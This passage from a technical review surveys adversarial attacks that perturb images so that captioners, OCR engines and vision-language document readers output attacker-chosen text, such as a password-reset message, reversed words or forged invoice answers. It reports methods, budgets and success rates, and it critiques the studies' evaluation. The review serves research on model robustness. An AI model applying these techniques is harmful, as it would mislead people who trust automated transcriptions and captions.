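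Finally, the tester should add random noise with the same budget to the same images. If noise changes the output as often as the computed perturbation does, the optimisation has contributed nothing. The noise needs to be as strong as the perturbation, since weaker noise would make the attack look better than it is. One way to match them is to move each pixel value up or down at random by the full budget. Sun and colleagues plan controls with noise, blur and JPEG compression, and ten repeated queries of each clean page to measure how much the transcription varies by itself. They had not completed these runs when they published their pilot results, so the pilot can't separate the effect of the attack from ordinary instability.

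### Scoring transcriptions

The character error rate (CER) is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn the output into the correct text, divided by the length of the correct text. The word error rate (WER) is the same measure for words. Exact match is stricter and requires the output to be identical to the correct text.

In the penicillin sentence, changing "not" to "now" gives a CER of 1/41 (2.4%) and a WER of 1/7 (14%). Exact match counts this as an error, but it would count a missing full stop the same way. For a document where one wrong word can be dangerous, a tester should also check the specific field that the attacker wants to change.

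Both error rates can exceed 100%. On one demonstration page, Sun and colleagues' attack sent DeepSeek-OCR into a loop, and the transcription grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters. The CER against the clean transcription must be above 250%, because restoring the original length alone takes 19,636 deletions. Yet the page would narrowly miss their success threshold of 0.05, because its similarity ratio was 0.0571.

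### Scoring captions

Captions are harder to score because many different sentences can describe the same picture. One option is to compare embeddings from CLIP, a model trained to give matching pictures and sentences similar embeddings. Xie and colleagues point out that a rise in similarity to the target caption from 40% to 45% doesn't show whether the attack worked. Zhang and colleagues' results support this. After their attack, the average CLIP similarity between LLaVA's captions and the original pictures fell only from 0.315 to 0.297, but a model used to evaluate the captions classified 55.4% of them as not describing those pictures.

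Keyword matching is easier to interpret. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), which introduced M-Attack, assigns three keywords to each target image and reports how often a caption matches at least one, more than half, or all of them. It uses GPT-4o to judge the matches. Under the prompt in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), a keyword matches if the description mentions or implies it, so "puppy" could count for "dog".

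The same two papers also use a language model to judge overall meaning. The attacked model captions both the altered image and the target image, and the judge rates the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1. Both papers count an attack as successful if the score is at least about 0.3. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a higher threshold of 0.5 for its main results, and *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports results at both 0.3 and 0.7.

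The choice of threshold can change the measured success rate considerably. When the stage-wise study raised it to 0.8, its own attack succeeded in 19% of cases on average across four models, and M-Attack in 11%. A low threshold may also count accurate captions as successful attacks, because the judge compares the caption with the target, not with the original picture. If both pictures show people on a street, an accurate caption of the unaltered image might already score 0.3. Testers can measure this effect by also giving the judge captions of the clean images.

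Xie and colleagues have a judge score each caption 0 if it still resembles the original, 0.5 if it resembles neither the original nor the target, and 1 if it matches the target. Their formula for the target rate averages these scores, so a caption that is merely wrong counts as half a success. For their attack on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, they report a target rate of 14.5% and a fool rate, the share of captions that no longer fit the original, of 28.4%. If the reported target rate follows that formula, only about 0.6% of the captions matched the target, and 27.8% were wrong in some other way. Separate counts of wrong captions and of captions that contain what the attacker wanted would avoid this confusion.

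Judge models can also disagree. Zhang and colleagues show their judge the original picture and ask whether the caption could reasonably describe it. When they compared four judge models on 100 examples, pairs of judges agreed on between 84% and 98% of them. This is reassuring, but as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, it measures only consistency between the models, not how often people would give the same verdict.

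### One caption under different scores

Suppose the captioner outputs "A man is riding a bicycle along a street" for a photograph of a man cycling along a city street. An attacker wants "A man is riding a brown horse along a beach", but the attack produces "A man is riding a bicycle along a beach". The keywords are "man", "horse" and "beach". Suppose also that the judge rates the new caption's similarity to the target at 0.6.

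| Score | Result | Does the attack succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the target | Different | No |
| WER against the target | 20% | Depends on the cut-off |
| At least one keyword | 2 of 3 | Yes |
| More than half the keywords | 2 of 3 | Yes |
| All keywords | 2 of 3 | No |
| Judge, threshold 0.3 or 0.5 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Judge, threshold 0.7 | 0.6 | No |
| Similarity ratio to the original caption of 0.05 or less | About 0.89 | No |

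The caption gets the place wrong, but it doesn't mention the horse the attacker wanted. "Man" also counts as a matched keyword, although it was already in the original caption. If a study published its captions alongside its success rate, readers could see such cases.

Even with a suitable score, the conclusion depends on how the tester produced the error:

| Type of test | Conclusion it permits |
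|---|---|
| Optimised perturbation that succeeds | A harmful perturbation exists for these images, within this budget and pipeline |
| Optimised perturbation that fails | This attack found no harmful perturbation with this much effort, but a stronger one might |
| Output substitution | A given false caption or transcription would do this much damage if an attack produced it |
| Random noise, blur or compression | The system makes this many errors on images with ordinary damage |

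## Experiments on captioning models with full access to the model

An attacker with full access to a captioner can choose a false caption and then search for a perturbation that produces it. Researchers did this in 2017 with captioners built from a convolutional and a recurrent network, and later with vision-language models.

### Raising the probability of a chosen caption

The attacker looks for a perturbation within the budget that minimises the caption loss from the previous section. This maximises the sum of the log-probabilities of the caption's words, each given the altered image and the words before it.

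Suppose the photograph shows an empty street, the chosen caption is "Two dogs on a sofa", and the captioner gives each of the five words a probability of 0.001. The whole caption then has a probability of 0.001⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵. If a perturbation raises each word's probability to 0.9, the caption's probability rises to 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

| State of the image | Probability of each word | Probability of the caption | Loss |
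|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.001 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 34.5 |
| Partly optimised | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ | 11.5 |
| One word lagging | 0.9, but 0.001 for "sofa" | 0.0007 | 7.3 |
| Fully optimised | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

In the third row, "sofa" accounts for about 94% of the remaining loss, so the attacker gains most by working on that word. In real captions, the loss is spread less evenly across words than in this example. After "Two dogs on", a captioner probably favours "a" already, and most of the effort goes into words like "dogs" and "sofa".

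The loss scores "sofa" as if the captioner had already generated "Two dogs on a", whether or not it would have. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Attention Hijacking* that this shortcut, known as teacher forcing, avoids computing gradients through the model's own word-by-word generation. But if the captioner actually begins with "An empty", the high probability of "sofa" after "Two dogs on a" doesn't affect the caption. The attacker therefore has to run the captioner without supplying the earlier words to find out whether the perturbation works.

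A decoder that always picks the most probable word will write the whole target caption once each target word is the most probable at its position, so the caption's probability doesn't have to reach 0.59. Five words with probabilities just over 0.5 are enough, although the caption as a whole then has a probability of only about 0.03. Chen and colleagues based their main loss on this idea. It measures how far each target word's score is below the highest score of any other word, and it stops raising a word's score once that word leads by a set margin.

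### Scenes, keywords and whole sentences

An attack on the encoder alone ignores the words and aims for the embedding of another picture. It is cheaper, but gives the attacker less control:

| Target | What the attacker chooses | Parts of the model used | Control over the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of another picture | A scene | Encoder | None |
| Keywords | One or more words | Encoder and decoder | Those words, in any order |
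| Whole caption | Every word | Encoder and decoder | Complete |

Zini and colleagues tested encoder attacks on 1,000 random pairs of photographs. They counted a targeted attack as successful if a judge model found that the altered photograph's description had the same main idea as the target's. With a budget of about 13/255, targeted attacks succeeded 41% of the time on Granite-Vision, 26% on FastVLM, 9% on Qwen2.5-VL and 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. Quadrupling the budget raised the rate for Qwen2.5-VL to 25% but made little difference to the others. Untargeted attacks, which only had to destroy the original description, succeeded at least 93% of the time on every model, even at the smallest budget.

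On Qwen2.5-VL, an encoder attack took about 100 seconds per image, while optimising through the whole model took more than 20 minutes and still failed. That failure was probably due to the optimiser, because other researchers have since attacked the same model family through the whole network with high success rates.

An encoder attack can make the model mistake a tank for an ambulance. To make the model output "Please reset your password", the attacker would need a picture that the model already describes in those words. An attack that targets the whole caption doesn't need such a picture.

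### Show-and-Fool

Chen and colleagues tested their method, Show-and-Fool, on 1,000 photographs from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes with captions written by people. They set the target for each photograph to the caption that Show-and-Tell had produced for a different photograph. This ensured that the captioner could produce the target sentence. They note that a captioner trained without passive sentences could not produce one. The results therefore apply to typical captions, not to every sentence an attacker might want.

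The method minimises the caption loss and the size of the perturbation together, with a weight that balances the two, and sets no fixed limit on the perturbation's size. Show-and-Tell produced the exact target caption for 95.8% of the photographs. For the rest, its captions still tended to resemble the target.

The perturbations were very small, with an average L2 norm of 2.21 on pixel values scaled from −1 to 1. For an image of 299 by 299 pixels, the usual input size for Inception-v3, this is an RMS change of about half a level out of 255. Changing every pixel value by 1/255 of the range would be about twice as large, although single pixels in Show-and-Fool's images could change by more than the average. Chen and colleagues call the results visually identical to the originals, which is plausible at that size but based on their own impression. Rounding the values to save an ordinary image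 file could erase much of the perturbation.

In the keyword version, the attacker specifies one to three words that the caption should include and leaves the rest of the sentence unconstrained. For each keyword, the loss uses the position where that word is closest to being the top choice. Two keywords can be the leading candidates for the same position, such as "dog" and "cat" after "A", but only one can appear there. The method therefore stops counting a position for one keyword when another is already the top choice there. An attack on a photograph of a cake with the keywords "dog", "cat" and "frisbee" produced the caption "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee."

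Success rates were 97.1% for one keyword, 97.5% for two and 96.0% for three. The perturbations for three keywords had an average L2 norm of 2.63, larger than those for a whole caption. This may be because the method had to find a workable sentence as well as the pixel changes, whereas a whole-caption target supplies the sentence.

### Redirecting a vision-language model at 1/255

Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, applied the same objective to OpenFlamingo, an open VLM with 9 billion parameters. They were concerned that honest users might ask a model about an image someone else had altered and trust a false caption because the model is usually reliable. For that reason, they kept the perturbation budget to 1/255 or 4/255.

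The experiments used two target captions, "Please reset your password" and "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination", on photographs from MSCOCO. An attack succeeded if the model's output contained the complete target. OpenFlamingo can also receive example images with captions before the photograph it describes, so the experiments also tested what happens when an attacker controls those examples too.

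| Images perturbed | Password caption, 1/255 | Password caption, 4/255 | Vaccination caption, 1/255 | Vaccination caption, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The photograph, with no example images | 51.7% | 100% | 4.0% | 83.8% |
| The photograph, but not the four examples | 53.2% | 100% | 4.3% | 89.3% |
| The photograph and the four examples | 86.0% | 100% | 23.2% | 100% |

The vaccination caption was probably harder because it is twice as long, and every additional word must score highest at its position. However, two captions are too few to separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

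The rates at 1/255 also depended heavily on the number of attack steps. In a separate test on 100 photographs, targeted attacks succeeded in 12% of cases after 100 steps, 56% after 500 and 83% after 5,000. The table's figures come from 500 steps, the most the researchers had the computing capacity for in the full experiment. They expected more steps to raise the rates for the longer caption as well.

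Untargeted attacks needed far less effort. Schlarmann and Hein measured their effect with CIDEr, which compares a caption with human captions of the same picture and gives more weight to unusual phrases. OpenFlamingo scored 84.0 on unaltered photographs, 9.6 at 1/255 and 1.7 at 4/255. Human captions shuffled randomly among the photographs score about 3, so the captions at 4/255 were less similar to the correct ones than human captions of other pictures were.

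Many of the wrong captions at 1/255 were still fluent. The caption for a herd of horses described a giraffe trying to drink from a bucket, and the caption for a plane taking off described the actor Abe Vigoda watching the Super Bowl. Some captions at 4/255 were incoherent, including one that repeated "spider web" over and over. A user would be more likely to notice an incoherent caption than a fluent but wrong one.

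Of the VLM experiments, this one best supports the claim that a caption can change without a visible change to the picture. In the bird study described earlier, few viewers spotted perturbations at 1/255, although those perturbations were made to fool classifiers.

### Control over every word

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, claim they can precisely control every token in a VLM's output. Their Vision-language model Manipulation Attack maximises the probability of a chosen text on four open models, LLaVA, Phi-3, Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-VL. In one demonstration, all four responded to "Please describe the image" with "The Thirty-Ninth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems."

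The objective is much the same as in the earlier work, and the main advance is in the search. The researchers found that PGD could not produce exact outputs on LLaVA with random pairs of images and prompts. They attribute this partly to each word's dependence on earlier ones, which gives the search many places to get stuck, and partly to clipping, which makes the gradient jump when a pixel reaches its limit. Their method replaces clipping with a smooth function that keeps every value within the budget, and it averages gradients over successive steps. On Phi-3, the two changes raised the success rate from 71% to 96% and reduced the average number of steps from 104 to 26.

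For the main test, Wang, Wang and colleagues combined 5 prompts, 10 images and 10 target texts. Two of the prompts were unsafe requests, according to the first version of the paper. The attack's average success rate was about 90%, and rates for individual prompts ranged from 78% to 100%.

That average is less reliable than it looks. The table of results doesn't state a perturbation budget, so it is hard to compare with Schlarmann and Hein's figures. The rows for Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL are identical for four of the five prompts, which may be a copying error. The scoring method is also unclear, because the paper describes string matching as suitable for this task, but its appendix contains a prompt for GPT-4o to judge whether the target text had manipulated the response. The method matters because GPT-4o might accept a near miss, and a claim about every token requires an exact match.

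Other tests in the paper do state the budget. In one, the researchers used 518 photographs and asked each model whether a particular object was present. The models wrongly denied it in 0.3% to 6.7% of cases on unaltered photographs, and in at least 98.9% at a budget of 4/255. This is close to a caption attack in practice, because the model gives a false account of something a person can plainly see.

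Another experiment tested whether perturbations could make models perform the wrong task. With a perturbation of 4/255, Phi-3 captioned 97.6% of the pictures it was asked to classify. But it also captioned 81.4% of unaltered pictures, so the perturbation added only about 16 percentage points.

Wang, Wang and colleagues also propose using the attack to protect artwork. They perturbed 874 images of Van Gogh paintings so that a VLM asked to describe them would produce random tokens. At 4/255, GPT-4o judged the responses irrelevant for 78% to 90% of the paintings, depending on the model. At 16/255, the range was 93% to 99%.

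The researchers acknowledge, however, that the attack transfers poorly between model architectures, so an artist would have to guess in advance which model will process their pictures. Using 16/255 for better protection would also risk visible noise on the painting. The researchers also note that longer target texts are harder to produce, which limits both attackers and artists.

### CaptionFool and its seven patches

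In *CaptionFool*, Parekh (2026) looked for a single pattern that would change the caption BLIP gives any photograph. BLIP, a captioner from 2022, divides an image of 384 by 384 pixels into 576 patches of 16 by 16. The paper gives a total of 577, which presumably includes an extra token for the whole image.

The attack finds the patches that receive the most attention from the encoder across a batch of photographs. It then computes one pattern for those patches that raises the probability of the text "a picture of a" followed by the chosen term. Parekh computed the patterns on 20 photographs from Flickr and tested them on 50 unseen ones from MSCOCO.

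| Patches changed | Success with ordinary words | Success with offensive words | Success with offensive slang |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52% | 61% | 46% |
| 5 | 84% | 89% | 78% |
| 7 | 94% | 96% | 95% |

Parekh describes these as success rates for arbitrary captions, but the examples look more like a keyword attack. With "bottle" as the chosen word, one altered photograph produced "a person on a motorcycle with a bottle", which includes the word but doesn't follow the target form. Parekh also presents the ordinary words as absent from the MSCOCO captions used in training. This is doubtful for "cake", since Show-and-Tell, which was trained on the same collection, produced that word for the cake photograph in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

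The patches that CaptionFool alters are probably visible. Parekh argues that changing only a few patches keeps the attack imperceptible, but each one can still change a lot. CaptionFool adapts an earlier method, Patch-Fool, which sets no limit on the change to each pixel and leaves what Parekh calls a "noisy patch", similar to damage from a faulty sensor. CaptionFool clamps the pattern, but Parekh doesn't give the limit or report a test with viewers.

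Seven patches cover 1.2% of the image, so PSNR would understate a strong change to them, as it did for the black square on a white page. Each patch is one twenty-fourth as wide as the image, so a viewer would easily see such a change.

Parekh also tested a version that spreads the changes across the image to make it look more natural. It had to alter between 20% and 35% of the pixels. At 35%, it succeeded at least 84% of the time for each of the six words tested.

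CaptionFool is weak evidence that an attacker can change captions invisibly, because a person would still recognise the scene but might well notice the damaged squares. It also shows that altering about 1% of an image can determine an important word in BLIP's caption, and that an attacker can reuse the same pattern on new photographs. An invisible perturbation would have to do this while changing each pixel much less.

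### When the model belongs to someone else

These experiments prove that the weakness exists, and their success rates give a minimum for how vulnerable the models are. An outsider might still be unable to exploit a deployed system, since they may not know its weights, its prompt or how it processes images.

An unfamiliar prompt can be enough to defeat an attack. Wang, Liu and colleagues retested the manipulation attack on three open models, again with full access. They computed each perturbation for one question, then paired the altered image with similar questions and with questions that had nothing to do with the picture. They compared it with PGD and with their own method, Attention Hijacking. Each cell gives the success rate for the same, similar and unrelated questions, in that order:

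| Model | PGD | Manipulation attack | Attention Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69% / 52% / 24% | 99% / 51% / 8.6% | 98% / 86% / 67% |
| InternVL-2.5 | 93% / 34% / 3.5% | 94% / 3.5% / 0.1% | 98% / 97% / 96% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 27% / 12% / 1.6% | 86% / 15% / 0.3% | 88% / 79% / 66% |

With the original question, the manipulation attack did about as well as its inventors had reported. But when the question was replaced with a similar one, its success rate on InternVL-2.5 fell from 94% to 3.5%, while the simpler PGD attack still succeeded 34% of the time. The manipulation attack had apparently fitted its perturbation closely to one prompt. Wang, Wang and colleagues had described strong transfer between prompts on the same topic, but they illustrated it with a few examples on LLaVA, the model where transfer was also strongest in the retest.

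Wang, Liu and colleagues traced the difference to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. The response kept depending mainly on the image tokens when an attack carried over to a new question, but the question regained influence when the attack failed. Their method therefore adds a penalty when the target words draw too little on the image compared with the question. The improved results suggest that this explanation is at least partly right. They also show that changing the prompt is not a dependable defence against an attacker who plans for it. The prompt offers even less protection if a captioner uses the same one for every image, as an automatic image-description service might.

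Unknown weights are a greater obstacle. Chen and colleagues tried perturbations made for Show-and-Tell on a second captioner, Show-Attend-and-Tell. They compared captions using BLEU-4, which measures shared runs of up to four words on a scale from 0 to 1. With the gentlest settings, the second captioner's output was closer to its original captions (0.203) than to the target captions (0.109). With the strongest settings, the scores were 0.066 for the original captions and 0.245 for the target captions. The two captioners' descriptions of the same unaltered photographs scored 0.352 against each other, so the attack transferred fairly well. But the perturbations were also larger, with their average L2 norm rising from 3.3 to 21.8. The test was also easy, because both captioners used an Inception-v3 encoder and were trained on the same photographs.

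If a company captions uploaded pictures with an unmodified open model, an outside attacker who identifies the model can download the same weights and use them to compute perturbations, without relying on transfer from a different model. The results of these experiments then apply fairly directly to the company's service, provided the perturbations survive the resizing and compression that follow an upload.

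## Experiments on OCR and document readers

A page of print has one correct transcription, so an attacker can aim for a small error, such as a single wrong word or digit, and tell exactly whether it has appeared. Researchers first attacked recognisers that read one line at a time, and more recently models that take in a whole page.

### Training a line recogniser with CTC

The training data for a line recogniser usually pairs the image of a line with its text, without marking where each letter begins and ends. CTC, which merges repeats and deletes blanks, deals with this by considering every valid alignment, meaning every way of assigning characters and blanks to the slices that leaves the right text. Over three slices, the word "no" has five valid alignments, written here with an underscore for the blank:

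- n n o
- n o o
- n _ o
- _ n o
- n o _

CTC multiplies the probabilities of the readings within each alignment, then adds up the products:

P(text | image) = sum over all valid alignments of P(reading 1 | image) × P(reading 2 | image) × …

The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of this total. In training, developers adjust the network's weights to lower the loss for the correct text. An attacker with full access to the network instead adjusts the image's pixels to lower the loss for a false text.

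Suppose an attacker wants the recogniser to read "no" as "do", and finds a perturbation that changes the probabilities for the first two slices:

| Slice | Original image | Altered image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n 0.8, d 0.1, blank 0.1 | n 0.2, d 0.7, blank 0.1 |
| 2 | n 0.2, d 0.1, o 0.3, blank 0.4 | n 0.1, d 0.2, o 0.3, blank 0.4 |
| 3 | o 0.9, blank 0.1 | o 0.9, blank 0.1 |

The alignments of "do" are the same as those of "no", with d in place of n:

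| "no" | Original | Altered | "do" | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n n o | 0.144 | 0.018 | d d o | 0.009 | 0.126 |
| n o o | 0.216 | 0.054 | d o o | 0.027 | 0.189 |
| n _ o | 0.288 | 0.072 | d _ o | 0.036 | 0.252 |
| _ n o | 0.018 | 0.009 | _ d o | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| n o _ | 0.024 | 0.006 | d o _ | 0.003 | 0.021 |
| Total | 0.690 | 0.159 | Total | 0.084 | 0.606 |

The perturbation lowers the loss for "do" from 2.48 to 0.50, and the recogniser outputs "do". The attacker doesn't have to decide which slices should contain the d, because the loss falls when any alignment that produces the word becomes more likely.

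### Words read as their opposites

Song and Shmatikov (2018) used this loss in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* to attack Tesseract, a popular open-source OCR program. They tested version 4.00 alpha, which is now many years old. Their method minimises both the CTC loss for the false text and the size of the perturbation, much as Show-and-Fool does for captions.

They took 120 pairs of opposites with similar spellings from the dictionary database WordNet, such as "hire" and "fire" or "ascend" and "descend", and produced images of the words in 16 fonts. Tesseract read at least 96% of the unaltered words correctly in every font. After they altered the images, it read between 79% and 97% of the words as their opposites, depending on the font, and at least 90% in 14 of the fonts.

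Song and Shmatikov call the changes minor but did not test them on people. The changes had an average L2 norm of about 3, on pixel values scaled from −1 to 1. For a word image of 40 by 150 pixels, that would be an RMS change of about 5 levels out of 255, roughly ten times the average in Show-and-Fool's photographs. The change would also be easier to see on white paper.

A perturbation that makes Tesseract read "include" as "exclude" may not make it read "internally" as "externally", even though both changes replace "in" with "ex". Tesseract uses a recurrent network, so its reading of each slice of the image depends on the neighbouring letters. The attacker therefore has to compute a new perturbation for each line.

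Song and Shmatikov also attacked whole documents, altering only the lines that contained their target words. In one of Hillary Clinton's published emails, Tesseract read "Tuesday, May 19" as "Thursday, May 21" and "5 minutes" as "50 minutes". In another, a NATO statement about Afghanistan, it read "increase" as "decrease" and "increases" as "decreases", so the United States appeared to be withdrawing forces. Song and Shmatikov chose these examples, so they don't show how often an attack on a full document works. Words from the list of opposites appear in 2,207 of the 7,945 emails, so an attacker would have many opportunities to try.

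### Effects on later text analysis

When a program passes OCR output straight to another model, false text has to mislead only that model and needn't make sense to a person. For each word in a document, Song and Shmatikov looked for the similarly spelled replacement that most reduced a classifier's confidence in the correct label. They applied the most damaging replacements first and stopped once the classifier chose the wrong label. They then perturbed the page image so that Tesseract would output the false text.

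In one film review, "a whole lot of fun" became "a whole lot of junk", and "the best of" became "too mess too". A classifier's positive score for the review fell from 0.91 to 0.07.

| Documents | Tesseract's accuracy in producing the false text | Effect on the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 250 short film reviews | 92% | Accuracy fell from 100% to 5% |
| 250 longer film reviews | 88.7% | Accuracy fell from 100% to 0% |
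| 250 newsgroup posts on four topics | 84.8% | It assigned 86.3% to the topic the attacker chose |

The researchers selected these documents from those whose false versions had already fooled the classifier as plain text. The table therefore shows that the effect mostly persists when the text is read from an image, but not how often an attack on a random document would succeed. To push the classifier's confidence to the chosen level, the researchers had to change about 30% of the words in a short review, but only 1% to 2% in a longer one.

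In another experiment, Song and Shmatikov replaced some of a classifier's training reviews with false text. The retrained classifier was less accurate on normal reviews. The experiment used output substitution, because they inserted the text directly. Separately, they perturbed images of 300 such reviews, and Tesseract produced the false text with 91.3% accuracy. The attack had to change an average of 87% of the words in each review, so the perturbation would cover nearly the whole text.

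### Why printed copies largely failed

Tesseract received all of these images as digital files. An attacker who sends a paper letter needs a perturbation that still works after printing and scanning. Song and Shmatikov therefore computed perturbations that worked at several image scales and made Tesseract very confident in the false word. They printed the images on A4 paper and scanned them at 72 dots per inch. In their successful example, Tesseract read "Superiority" as "inferiority". The perturbation's L2 norm was 14.3, about five times as large as in their digital examples, and the noise was easier to see.

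Stronger perturbations can also fail because Tesseract returns nothing for images it classifies as too noisy. It rejected one altered image of the word "implicitly" even though the perturbation had a norm of only 2.34. In a test on 500 word images, rejections became more common as the perturbation grew. A printed perturbation has to be strong enough for the scanner to capture but weak enough for Tesseract to accept, and these requirements usually conflicted.

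The digital perturbations did not transfer to other OCR programs either. OCRopus also uses a recurrent network, but it first turns every pixel black or white, which removes almost all of the perturbation. GOCR and the older version of Tesseract split each line into separate characters before reading them.

### Watermarks over lines of text

Chen and Xu tested their watermark disguise on a Chinese line recogniser that distinguishes 5,989 characters. In each of 158 sentences, the attack had to make the recogniser misread one character as a similar-looking one that changed the meaning, for example turning "drive on the left" into "drive on the right". Each pixel in the permitted area could change by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 (51/255). They also gave the altered images to Tesseract, which they had not used to compute the perturbations.

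| Where the attack could change pixels | Chosen text from the attacked recogniser | Chosen text from Tesseract |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the line | 92.4% | 19.6% |
| Inside the watermark's outline | 60.8% | 19.0% |
| Inside the outline, darkening only | 52.5% | 19.6% |
| Inside the outline, over a pale watermark | 55.1% | 0% |
| Around the edges of the letters | 87.3% | 19.6% |

The watermark was always in the centre of the line, so it could miss the character that had to change. Changes around the edges of the letters avoided this problem, and readers might take them for a printing defect. The transfer to Tesseract is higher than expected from Song and Shmatikov's results, possibly because the budget was large.

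In the two real-world examples, the recogniser read the driving licence number NHL12506717 as NAL12505717 and misread revenue figures in a paragraph from a company's annual report.

Later that year, Chen, Sun and Xu (2020) presented an improved version in *FAWA*, short for Fast Adversarial Watermark Attack. The attack first computes an ordinary perturbation to find the area that matters most, then places the watermark there and optimises the pixels inside it. Against Calamari-OCR, an open-source line recogniser, it produced the chosen text every time in five fonts when the watermark was correctly placed. It could replace single letters or whole words, including unrelated ones such as "amazon" for "tennis".

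The attack also required 60% less perturbation and 78% fewer steps on average than attacks without a watermark. However, the perturbation figure apparently covers only the changes made on top of the watermark, which are less visible than the watermark itself. The watermark's grey differs from white paper by 81 levels, so a watermark covering just 1% of the image would produce a mean squared error of about 66. The reported errors for single-letter changes with one of the two methods range from only 0.7 to 12.7.

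Even without optimisation, plain watermarks reduced Calamari-OCR's accuracy from 100% to 6.6% for text in Courier, a thin font, and to between 53% and 77% for the other four fonts. Adding the perturbation lets an attacker control the error. That control depends on the watermark's position. When Chen, Sun and Xu moved it about 10 pixels away from the target letter, the success rate fell to between 36% and 45% in every font except Courier.

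Deleting a letter took less perturbation than replacing or inserting one. CTC makes deletion easier because a letter that becomes faint enough for the recogniser to classify as a blank disappears from the output.

### Forged answers about invoices

*Counterfeit Answers* (Pintore, Pintor and colleagues, December 2025) reports attacks on Pix2Struct and Donut, two fairly small models that answer questions about a document without a separate OCR step. The experiments used 1,000 invoice images with five questions each. The attacker has full access to the model and knows the question in advance. The second assumption is reasonable when a company asks the same question about every invoice, such as "What is the total?"

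The attack uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to raise the probability of a chosen answer. For Donut, the usual loss stopped improving too early, so the researchers switched to a loss that acts only on words that are not yet the model's top choice. They saved the altered documents as images and tested them on unmodified copies of the models, so the perturbations had to still work after the real image processing.

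In the whole-page version, any pixel could change by up to 8/255 for Pix2Struct or 32/255 for Donut. In the patch version, only pixels in a square in the bottom-right corner could change, by up to 96/255. The square's sides were 15% as long as the page's shorter side, so it would cover about 1.6% of an A4 page.

| Model | Whole page, one answer | Patch, one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pix2Struct | Nearly 100% | Almost 100% |
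| Donut | Just under 80% | Below 20% |

An attack counted as successful only if the output exactly matched the chosen answer. Success rates fell when the attack had to control several answers on the same page, and for Donut they were already close to zero with two answers.

Pintore and colleagues describe the whole-page perturbations as visually imperceptible. That is hard to believe for a perturbation of 32/255 on a mostly white page, because people often noticed 16/255 in photographs. They describe the patch more cautiously as inconspicuous. A reader would probably see a noisy square but might take it for a stamp or a damaged code.

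The forged answers were also less dangerous than the title suggests. The targets were stock phrases such as "No Answer", "Unclear" and "Retry", which a program that expects a number could easily reject. According to the paper, the method extends to any text, including false amounts, but the main experiments did not test this.

The researchers also report little damage to the answers they did not attack. But their formula counts every wrong answer as damage, including those the model would have got wrong without the attack. On the unaltered invoices, the average similarity between the models' answers and the correct ones was only 51% for Pix2Struct and 41% for Donut, so about half the answers or more must have contained some error. The low damage figures probably come from a different calculation or from questions the models had answered correctly.

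### Watermarks that disrupt whole pages

*When Watermarks Turn Adversarial* (Han, Dang and colleagues, October 2026) describes an attack that doesn't require knowing the question. The attack repeats the word "confidential" diagonally across a page, covering about 8% of the area, and changes only the pixels within the strokes. It optimises those pixels to make the encoder's representation of the page as different as possible from that of the clean page. Giving extra weight to areas that still resemble the original raised the success rate on Qwen2.5-VL from 87.6% to 96.8%. The attacker needs full access to the encoder and doesn't choose what the model will say.

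The main test used 1,285 document pages with 5,349 questions. A judge model decided how many of the questions that each VLM had originally answered correctly it now got wrong:

| Change to the page | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain watermark | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| Watermark with random noise | 5.2% | 8.3% |
| Optimised watermark | 96.8% | 71.9% |

The random noise had about the same strength as the optimised changes and stayed within the same strokes, so neither the watermark nor the amount of noise explains the damage. The share of Qwen2.5-VL's answers that exactly matched a correct one, a score that doesn't depend on the judge, also fell from 86.5% to 2.0%.

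The optimised strokes could change by as much as half the brightness range, but people could still read the documents. Fifteen volunteers each rated 200 pages and said they could read all the text on 97.9% of the pages altered for Qwen2.5-VL and 97.6% of those altered for InternVL2.5, compared with 98.4% for plain watermarks and 99.2% for clean pages. Han and colleagues did not ask whether the watermark looked suspicious, which matters more than legibility for an attack that relies on people ignoring the watermark.

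When the watermark mainly covered empty areas rather than text, the attack still succeeded on 99.1% of questions for Qwen2.5-VL, but on only 21.6% for InternVL2.5. This is likely because Qwen2.5-VL relates distant parts of the page to one another, while InternVL2.5 splits the page into tiles.

MinerU2.5, a model that converts pages into structured text, failed for a different reason. It first identifies blocks such as paragraphs and tables, then reads each one. On 1,651 pages, the optimised watermark raised the edit distance, where 0 means a perfect transcription, from 0.064 with a plain watermark to 0.839. Han and colleagues then separated the two stages on a sample of 200 pages:

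| Blocks identified from | Text read from | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Altered page | Altered page | 0.847 |
| Clean page | Altered page | 0.072 |
| Altered page | Clean page | 0.843 |

MinerU2.5 could still read the altered words if given their location, but it detected no blocks on 37 of the 200 pages.

The attack has practical limits. Computing a watermark took about 17 minutes per page for Qwen2.5-VL. Limiting images to 1,280 pixels on the longer side cut the attack's success rate on a smaller sample from 97.6% to 16.6%, though a version optimised for several sizes reached 32.9%. The watermarks transferred better between closely related models. Those made for InternVL2.5 succeeded on 50.1% of questions with a smaller model from the same family, where plain watermarks caused errors on 12.1%. On Qwen2.5-VL they succeeded on 11.4%, compared with 5.2% for plain watermarks.

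### An attack that sees only the text

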